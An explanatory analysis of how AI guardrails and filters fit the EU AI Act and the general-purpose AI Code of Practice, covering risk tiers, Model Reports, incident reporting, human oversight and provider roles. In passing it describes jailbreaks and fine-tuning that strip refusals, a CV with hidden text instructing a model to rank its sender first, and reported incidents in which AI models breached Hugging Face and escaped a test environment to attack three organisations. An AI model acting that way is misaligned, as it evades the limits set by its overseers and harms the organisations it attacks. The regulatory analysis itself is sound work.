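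Measure 4.1 governs how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. A signatory defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Suppose the travel company's supplier is preparing a new model. It sets its second tier for biological risk at the point where novices, with the model's help, can complete half of a set of harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of growing a dangerous pathogen. In the tests, novices complete 45% of the tasks.

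The model appears to be below the tier, but Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. The margin must account for improvements after the test, the possibility that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and mitigations that people circumvent or switch off. If the supplier has chosen a margin of ten percentage points, it has to treat the tier as reached. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and does not specify a number, so two companies with the same test result could reach different decisions.

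If a supplier defines its tiers purely by capability, a model stays in the same tier after a filter is added, because it can still do everything it could before. Each signatory's safety framework, a document setting out how it manages systemic risks, must describe which mitigations it would need at each tier. A filter can be one of these mitigations, and with them in place, the supplier may be able to justify the remaining risk.

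Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment. This is stricter than a promise to install good filters, because signatories may conclude that no available filter is good enough.

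The company that wants to sell the model also makes the decision, which is an obvious weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, evaluation results. Their objection is especially strong for safety margins, where a small change in the company's favour can decide whether it releases a model.

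### What makes a filter an appropriate mitigation

Measure 5.1 commits signatories to appropriate safety mitigations throughout a model's life. Its eight examples include "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. A provider can choose among them, but the mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

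A provider therefore has to test its filter against people who are trying to defeat it, as well as show that it catches plainly worded requests. A later section describes the methods and results of such tests. The measure sets no pass mark, but the European Commission's chapter gives some indication of the standard. The chapter's glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond that. According to the chapter's first recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, so a provider that only copies its competitors' filters may fall short.

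Filters and refusal training also fail in different ways. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals, but a filter on the provider's server keeps running after a customer fine-tunes the model through the API. The filter may miss an answer in code or in a rare language, which a model with good refusal training might have refused to give. This is a good reason to use both, although the Code does not prescribe any particular combination.

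### The Model Report

Signatories explain their decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe every safety mitigation, how it fulfils Measure 5.1, and its limitations, so a general claim to use "industry-leading safeguards" is unlikely to satisfy it. A useful entry for a filter would state which subjects and languages the filter covers, how often attackers got past it, and whether it can recognise a request that a user has spread over several conversations.

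The report must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities. This helps the AI Office see how much safety depends on filters. If a model is very dangerous when unprotected and has only one filter, a single successful jailbreak matters far more than it would for a weaker model. Signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the Office asks. For monitoring after release, they must also give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

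A signatory normally sends the AI Office its report by the day of release, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It must update the report when something materially undermines its case for release, such as a newly published jailbreak that defeats the filter. For its most capable models, it must generally provide an update at least every six months.

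Deliberate changes need more care. The chapter treats versions with different mitigations as versions of the same model. If the supplier loosens its filter because customers complain about false alarms, and this materially weakens the case for release, it should finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Product teams used to adjusting thresholds every week may find this hard to accept.

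### Incident reports

The time limits for a first report depend on the harm, and run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

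Under Measure 9.2, signatories also investigate the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any failure or circumvention of the mitigations. A filter's log is often the only detailed record of these. If the supplier deletes its logs after 24 hours and learns of a breach a week later, it can still report the breach but may never find out how the attacker got past the filter. The European Commission therefore wants signatories to record relevant information before an incident occurs, and lists privacy-preserving logging among the possible methods. Staff still have to recognise an incident and send the report. They will first learn of many incidents from a customer or the press, because a filter raises no alarm about an attack it fails to recognise.

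### Customers' filters and downloadable weights

The safety and security chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but a provider assessing a model must also consider the software around it, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee that software. A filter on the provider's own servers clearly counts as a mitigation, since every request to the hosted model passes through it.

A supplier cannot rely on one customer's filter, because it must show that the model's systemic risks are acceptable across all the ways it makes the model available. The travel company may block every question unrelated to travel, which makes its assistant nearly useless for designing a weapon, but another customer can use the same model without any filter. The supplier can require filters by contract or offer customers tools to reduce the risk, which is another example in Measure 5.1. It then needs evidence that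 customers use them. The supplier's own filter against weapons questions, in turn, does not help the travel company enforce its €300 refund limit.

If a provider publishes a model's weights for download, its hosted filter does not cover the copies that others run, as with open image generators. Measure 5.1 requires providers to take their release strategy into account, and the chapter lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. If data cleaning and refusal training do not protect such a model well enough, the provider may have to withhold the weights. It can also start with a hosted version and publish the weights later if monitoring raises no concerns.

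### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

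The travel company would stay far below this threshold by fine-tuning its assistant on old customer conversations. Adding a filter or a system prompt involves no training. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the company must also meet the duties in Article 55.

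Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of safety. Undoing a model's safety training can take only a tiny fraction of the threshold, so a company that does this will usually not become a model provider, though it may be the provider of any AI system it sells under its own name. The original provider remains responsible for the model, and under Measure 5.1 its mitigations were supposed to withstand fine-tuning attacks. This gives providers a reason to protect their models, but current methods may not be able to give open-weight models the protection expected.

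### Signatories and the legal weight of the Code

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI, the developer of Grok (Soares calls the company X), signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed. xAI and Meta still have all the legal duties, and must prove compliance by other means for the parts of the Code they have not signed.

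The Code gives no presumption of conformity because the Act reserves that effect for harmonised standards. Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. This is weaker than a presumption because a signatory still has to persuade the AI Office that it has followed the Code and that its measures are adequate. The Code's wording also makes an automatic presumption difficult, since somebody has to judge whether a given filter is "sufficiently robust".

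Signing has practical advantages. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. For example, an audited management system could help show that a company has assigned responsibility for risks.

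### What providers have published about their filters

The public learns less about filters than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may leave out details that would help attackers or reveal business secrets.

Safety documents that signatories published in 2025 describe some of their filters. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time for a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's July 2025 report on ChatGPT agent described a two-stage filter, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer may go to the user. Both companies focused these filters on a few severe risks, so customers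 cannot assume that they also cover fraud or discrimination.

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, it warned that attackers could fine-tune them to get round refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Companies using the models might need extra safeguards to match the protection of OpenAI's hosted services. The documents are more than a year old, and the filters have probably changed since.

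### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can use its powers in steps, from a request for information up to the withdrawal of a model. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model as for the other breaches, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover for these two.

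The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions also covered access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. A provider's filter logs and test records are directly relevant to this monitoring. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

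Two incidents in the summer made the requests more urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission demanded more information from both companies (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which could weaken any mitigation that depends on reading a model's reasoning.

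Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No fine against a model provider had been announced by then.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports this view, because its signatories accept that risk management includes development before release. But a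 voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act, so the Commission would have to tie any fine to a breach of the Act itself. It would have a stronger case if the models were already on the market. The relevant guardrails were the limits on what the agents could do and which networks they could reach. Customer-facing filters would not have helped, since neither incident involved a customer.

The AI Office also has a small staff for such work. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 employees, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Draft procedural rules would at least give the Office more time. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI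 Office restart 5-year fining clock*, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Providers therefore have good reason to keep records of their filters' performance long after they stop needing them for daily operations.

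## What a guardrail can and cannot do for a high-risk system

The travel company's tool for ranking job applicants is a high-risk system, so the company must comply with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act if it launches the tool in January 2028. These articles apply to the whole system, including its guardrails. For products under Annex I, some of these requirements can be limited where product law already protects people equally well. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

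Most of the technical standards for these articles do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only the standard on quality management had appeared. For now, a provider has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" filter is and be ready to defend that decision.

### Risk management and the order of preference

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must also update this assessment with what it learns after launch and take measures against the risks.

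The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the order in which a provider should choose these measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces each risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it informs deployers and, where appropriate, trains them.

Most guardrails belong to the second step, though the boundary is blurred because a guardrail is also part of the system's design. One way to distinguish the steps is to ask whether the hazard remains once the control is in place. If the travel company removes photographs before the model receives an application, the model cannot judge a face. If the company lets the model see the photographs and only blocks explanations that mention appearance, the model may still rank people by appearance. The first measure comes close to removing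 the risk by design, so a company that chose the second would need to explain why the first was not feasible. Lower cost would be a poor explanation, since the criterion is technical feasibility.

The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. It also has to consider how its measures interact. For example, a stricter fraud filter may reject more honest applicants, and better logs mean storing more personal data.

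The provider has to test before launch, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. Suppose the company decides that its filter must remove the applicant's age from at least 99.5% of 2,000 sample applications. If the filter misses the age in 30 of them, it has succeeded in only 98.5%, and the company has to improve it or find another measure. Lowering the threshold after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

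A filter can therefore be one of the measures, and its test results can be evidence. It cannot replace the provider's judgment about what the risks are, which of them are acceptable, or whether the system might harm children or other vulnerable groups, which Article 9 requires providers to consider.

### Why an output filter cannot repair training data

Article 10 applies to the data sets a provider uses to train, validate and test a model. They must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The provider must also examine them for biases that could endanger people, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

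The travel company might train its ranking model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, during which managers rarely hired women for technical posts. The model could learn to give lower scores to people with a career break, which is more common among women. It outputs a number from 0 to 100, and a filter would not flag a score of 61, even if the same applicant would have received 74 without the break. Someone would have to compare many applicants to detect the bias.

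The company could add a step that corrects the scores afterwards. Evening out the averages between men and women would require data on each applicant's sex, and using that data creates problems under data protection and discrimination law. The step would also not correct errors within each group, such as a preference for people who went to a certain school. Even if the correction worked perfectly, the data sets would still not meet the requirements of Article 10.

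An input filter can remove names and photographs, but a model may infer what these reveal from a sports club or a first language. And if the filter deletes every mention of ethnic origin, the company can no longer check whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows a provider to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must control access, not share the data with anyone else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The company could keep a small, protected test set for this purpose while the filter still removes the same details from live applications. The article also gives deployers a similar permission, which they previously lacked.

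A company that builds on a licensed language model usually can't inspect the data behind it. Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that such a company can rely on the training summary that Article 53 requires from the model's provider, and needs to document only the layers it controls, which are its fine-tuning data and the documents the system retrieves while answering. This division is sensible, but a general summary of web pages and books will hardly show that a model is suitable for judging Portuguese accountants, so the company has to show that with its own tests.

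### Documentation, logs and instructions

Under Article 11, the provider must, before launch, write technical documentation showing that the system complies with Articles 8 to 15, and must keep it up to date. A guardrail supplies some of this material, such as test results and its version history, but the provider must also explain what the guardrail does and why. Smaller companies, including small mid-caps, may use a simplified form, which the Commission is to provide and notified bodies must accept.

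Guardrails are more useful for Article 12. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes of these logs: they should help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitor the system after sale, and check its operation at the deployer's premises.

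A guardrail that logs only what it blocks does not meet these purposes. If an applicant complains of unfair treatment, the travel company needs the record of an application that passed every check and was still ranked last. It also needs to know which version of each filter was running that day and who last changed the threshold. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

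Article 13 requires instructions that allow deployers to interpret the system's output and use it properly. These instructions cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. A runtime message such as "held because the file contains hidden text" helps the recruiter who sees it, but it does not replace instructions on what the filter misses, which languages the provider tested, and which settings the deployer may change.

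### Why an automatic block is not human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
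- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

An automatic block gives people none of these abilities. Suppose a fraud filter rejects 40 genuine job applications on a Friday evening, and on Monday the recruiter sees only the applications that passed. Nobody has overseen the 40 rejections, and they need oversight too.

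The article requires oversight during use, and the overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". Choosing the filter's threshold is not enough, because it does not let a manager override the output for an application that arrives months later.

A guardrail can still support oversight if it refers cases to a person. The travel company could have the software hold suspicious applications for review and block any rejection until a recruiter confirms it. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Software can withhold the result until both have confirmed it, but it can't ensure that they check it carefully.

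Reviewers are often the weak point in human oversight. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, warned in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see such oversight "as a panacea". People do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they often cannot tell how a model reached its result. A recruiter who has to confirm 600 rankings in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and will probably agree with nearly all of them.

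*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats the Act's explicit mention of automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. The provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and being aware of a habit does not always change it. Guardrails can help by measuring what reviewers do. If a recruiter approves 99% of rankings in under five seconds each, the software can alert a manager. Guardrails can also make the bias worse, for example when a green "all checks passed" sign beside a ranking gives recruiters another reason not to read the application.

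### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must also declare the level of accuracy in the instructions (European Commission, *Article 15*).

A guardrail can distort the declared accuracy figure. Suppose the travel company tests its tool on 1,000 applications. The filter holds 50 as suspicious, and the tool correctly sorts 855 of the other 950 into suitable and unsuitable. The company could declare an accuracy of 90% by counting only those 950, but the tool gave a correct result for only 85.5% of all 1,000 applications. The company should declare both figures and state how many of the 50 held applications were genuine.

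Robustness means that the system keeps working when conditions change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes natural causes of failure from deliberate ones. One natural cause is distribution shift, where live data come to differ from the development data, for instance because a new kind of diploma becomes common. An input check can spot some unfamiliar documents and send them to a person, but it does not improve the model's ability to assess them.

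The article allows for backup and fail-safe plans, and a provider needs one for the guardrail itself. If the fraud classifier stops responding, the software can either hold every application or let them all through. Holding them is safer for the company but delays honest applicants, so the provider should choose before launch and document the decision.

The provider of a system that continues to learn must also address feedback loops. If the ranking tool favours graduates of one university, the company hires more of them, and their records become new training data. A runtime filter does not break that loop, because each hiring decision looks normal on its own.

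Article 15 also lists attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data or a pre-trained component, crafting inputs that cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information. Guardrails help most with the last two. For example, an applicant can hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first, and an input check can look for this by comparing the visible text with the text the software extracts. A runtime control can at best block some of the consequences of poisoned training data.

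The Omnibus also added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The company must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements.

### Duties of deployers

Under Article 26, deployers must take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, they must also assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" as well as support. If the travel company rents its ranking tool to a hotel chain with instructions to keep the fraud filter on, the chain breaches its duty to follow the instructions by switching the filter off to save time.

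Deployers also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. An input check can find missing pages or the wrong file format, but it is less useful for detecting that a manager uploads only applications from friends.

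No filter can carry out the remaining duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Public authorities must comply with registration duties.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those using systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private hotel chain that uses a high-risk system to recruit staff is not normally among them. The assessment describes who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what measures the deployer will take if a risk materialises. It can include a guardrail as one of the measures. Since the Omnibus, deployers can cite or copy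 relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office is to provide a questionnaire, but deployers still have to consider the people the system will affect.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

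Guardrail logs show what the guardrail blocked, but not what it missed. If the fraud filter blocks 200 manipulated applications in March and 120 in April, attacks may have declined, or applicants may have found a trick that the filter misses. The company can tell which only by having people check a random sample of the applications that passed. It should also collect complaints and compare results between groups of applicants.

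Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For systems that the AI Office supervises, providers now report to the Office, which forwards the relevant information to the national authority.

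Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool can qualify even if the filter flagged none of its scores.

If a filter fails and an incident follows, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers will want to repair the filter at once, so the provider should keep a copy of the old one, with its settings and logs, and tell the authorities before changing anything.

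### Can refusing high-risk uses keep a general assistant outside the class?

A general assistant can rank CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications if a user asks it to. Its provider might hope to avoid the high-risk duties by making it refuse these requests, but whether this works depends on the system's intended purpose.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it.

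Providers can reasonably argue that refusals help place a use outside a system's intended purpose. Under the Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider states, and a use the provider has clearly excluded is at most foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. A working refusal makes the exclusion credible and the excluded use harder to carry out. If the instructions rule out recruitment and the assistant declines to rank applicants, the provider's position is at least consistent.

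The general part of the draft focuses on how the provider describes and sells the product, and does not mention filters or refusals. A company that blocks requests to rank CVs but advertises the assistant's value to personnel departments on its website would probably fail. Refusals are also easy to get round. A user who is refused a ranking can ask the assistant to rate each applicant's strengths from one to ten, then sort the scores in a spreadsheet. If this works reliably, an authority could argue that ranking applicants is still a feasible and foreseeable use.

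The first position seems stronger if the provider clearly excludes the uses in all its materials. The refusal then supports the exclusion, but the draft does not strictly require it, and it is not sufficient by itself. If a customer still turns the assistant into a recruitment tool, Article 25 can make that customer the provider of a high-risk system.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category even though their use is listed in Annex III, provided they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A guardrail could keep a tool within such a task, such as converting CVs into a standard format without assessing them. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

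The guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but had not published it by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to use the guidelines as their starting point, so a provider that disagrees with them should record its reasons.

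### Can a guardrail itself be a safety component?

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of an Annex I product that needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex III also covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. A filter built solely to prevent harm might therefore be high-risk itself.

The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component in 2026. It is now a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety do not count, unless their failure would endanger people.

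Suppose a company sells an app that recommends insulin doses, a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. A language model drafts the advice, and a classifier blocks doses that would be dangerous for the patient. The literal wording fits this classifier well because its purpose is to reduce a risk to health, and if it fails, a patient may receive a dangerous dose.

There are good arguments for a narrower reading. The recital on the new definition shows that lawmakers wanted to stop the high-risk class from growing beyond what the risks justify. Many guardrails also do not concern health or physical safety. The filter that removes photographs from job applications protects people against discrimination, which the definition does not mention, and a filter for rude language protects a brand. A third argument, that the danger in the insulin app comes from the model and the classifier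 only fails to remove it, is weak because many safety devices, such as smoke alarms, guard against dangers they did not create.

The component can also be classified separately only if it is itself an AI system. According to the European Commission, not every software application or automated decision-making system meets that definition, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A trained classifier infers, but a line of code that rejects any dose above a fixed number probably does not. The simpler control could therefore avoid a classification that applies to the more sophisticated one, even if both protect the patient equally well.

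Some guardrails can therefore be high-risk systems themselves, though the consequences are often limited. If the classifier is built into the insulin app, the app's provider has to assess it anyway as part of the app. Under Article 25, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component with its product under its own name counts as the component's provider. High-risk status matters more to a firm that sells the classifier separately and advertises it for medical devices. A firm that sells a general filter for offensive language has much less reason for concern, because the intended purpose depends on how the firm describes its product.

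### Is changing a guardrail a substantial modification?

Providers adjust guardrails far more often than they retrain models, and any adjustment that counts as a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

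In an example from Paul and Nandy, a bank's chatbot gives advice related to creditworthiness and passes its assessment. Three weeks later, staff rebuild the document index it draws its answers from, and the share of invented statements rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody carries out a new assessment, because the model's weights are unchanged. Paul and Nandy conclude that neither rebuilding an index nor editing prompts clearly meets the threshold for a new assessment.

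The definition of a substantial modification does not mention weights, however, so not having changed the model is a poor defence. If accuracy has fallen below the declared level, compliance with Article 15 is affected, and if the provider had not planned for this, the change looks substantial. Paul and Nandy are right that the rule is hard to apply, since a provider often learns only afterwards that a small edit had a large effect.

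The same reasoning suggests answers for guardrails:

| Change after launch | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| Moving a threshold within a range that the provider tested and documented beforehand | Usually not, because the provider foresaw it |
| Adding a filter that stops leaks of personal data | Usually not, if tests show that accuracy and the treatment of different groups hold up |
| Replacing one supplier's classifier with another's | Depends on the tests; similar error rates point to no |
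| Removing a filter on which the provider relied under Article 9 or 15 | Very likely |
| Removing a block so that the system can serve a new high-risk use | Yes, because this alters the intended purpose |

Adding a guardrail can cause harm, so it should not always be exempt from a new assessment, even when it is meant to make the product safer. For example, a new fraud filter that mistakes foreign diplomas for forgeries would make the ranking tool less accurate and possibly discriminatory. It is better to plan likely changes in the first assessment, with limits and tests for each, so that it covers routine updates.

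Older systems stay exempt only until their design changes significantly, and the Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A company might leave an older system as it is for fear that adding a guardrail would end the exemption. A small filter is probably not a significant design change, but the text gives no examples, and this uncertainty discourages improvements that the Act should promote.

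### Who becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company in three situations. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets them out as follows:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
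- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The second situation means that changing a guardrail can change who is responsible for the system. If the hotel chain permanently removes the fraud filter from the rented ranking tool, and the tool therefore no longer meets Article 15, the chain may become the tool's provider. It would then need its own technical documentation and conformity assessment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these three situations, so for now deployers have little official help in judging how far they may change a control.

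The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but must cooperate with the new one. Under the Omnibus, this cooperation includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The maker of a general assistant therefore has a second reason to state its exclusions clearly.

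A company that only supplies a guardrail usually stays a supplier, but it needs a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system. The amended text explicitly names AI models among the supplies covered by this rule. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the rule exists so that providers who depend on bought-in parts can fully comply with the Act, and points out that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the roles in the Act suggest.

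Under Article 25(4), the recognised state of the art determines how much information and technical help the agreement has to cover. For a bought-in fraud filter, the travel company should ask for at least:

- error rates for each language and type of document, with the test method;
- known ways to get past the filter;
- notice before the supplier changes the classifier, and the option to stay on the old version while testing the new one;
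- access to the logs, and help within the deadlines for incident reports;
- permission to attack the filter in tests.

The third item is easy to overlook. If the supplier updates a hosted classifier, the travel company's high-risk system changes even though no one at the company decided to change it.

Suppliers will sometimes refuse to reveal how a filter works, because attackers or competitors could use the details. Paragraph 5 of the article protects trade secrets in the situations covered by paragraphs 2 and 3, but does not mention the supplier agreements in paragraph 4. Other trade secret law still applies, so the parties will have to negotiate what the supplier discloses. They could agree, for example, to share test results under a confidentiality clause. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. If the supplier gives too little information, the travel company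 remains responsible for the system and may have to buy a different filter.

### Turning the articles into automatic checks

Several research groups have tried to make software do more of this work. Paul and Nandy built a framework of 43 checks, each of which a system either passes or fails. Some run before a new version goes live, others decide whether it may go live, and the rest run during use. Each check leaves a record linked to the article it concerns. The framework covers these areas:

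| Area | Number of checks | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of data | 7 | 10, 11 and 53 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 5 | 10 and 13 |
| Human oversight | 7 | 14 |
| Robustness tests | 9 | 15 |
| Risk register | 8 | 9 |
| Logs | 7 | 12 |

AI agents can retrieve information, score a risk and make a recommendation in under two seconds, which is too fast for a reviewer to intervene. For its checks on human oversight, the framework therefore sorts actions into three kinds. The software pauses irreversible actions until a person approves them. It carries out reversible actions of moderate risk at once, but puts them in a queue that people must review within a fixed time. For the remaining actions, people review a sample large enough to detect a specified rate of error. The framework also compares the length of the queue with the number of reviewers, which would identify the recruiter with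 600 rankings a day.

The risk register deals with gradual change. When staff rebuild the document index or edit a prompt, the software detects the change and starts a new evaluation. The least serious signals trigger automatic robustness tests within four hours. More serious ones also trigger a human review within 48 hours, and signs of a new capability in the model lead to a full reassessment. In the bank's case, the rebuilt index alone would have triggered new tests.

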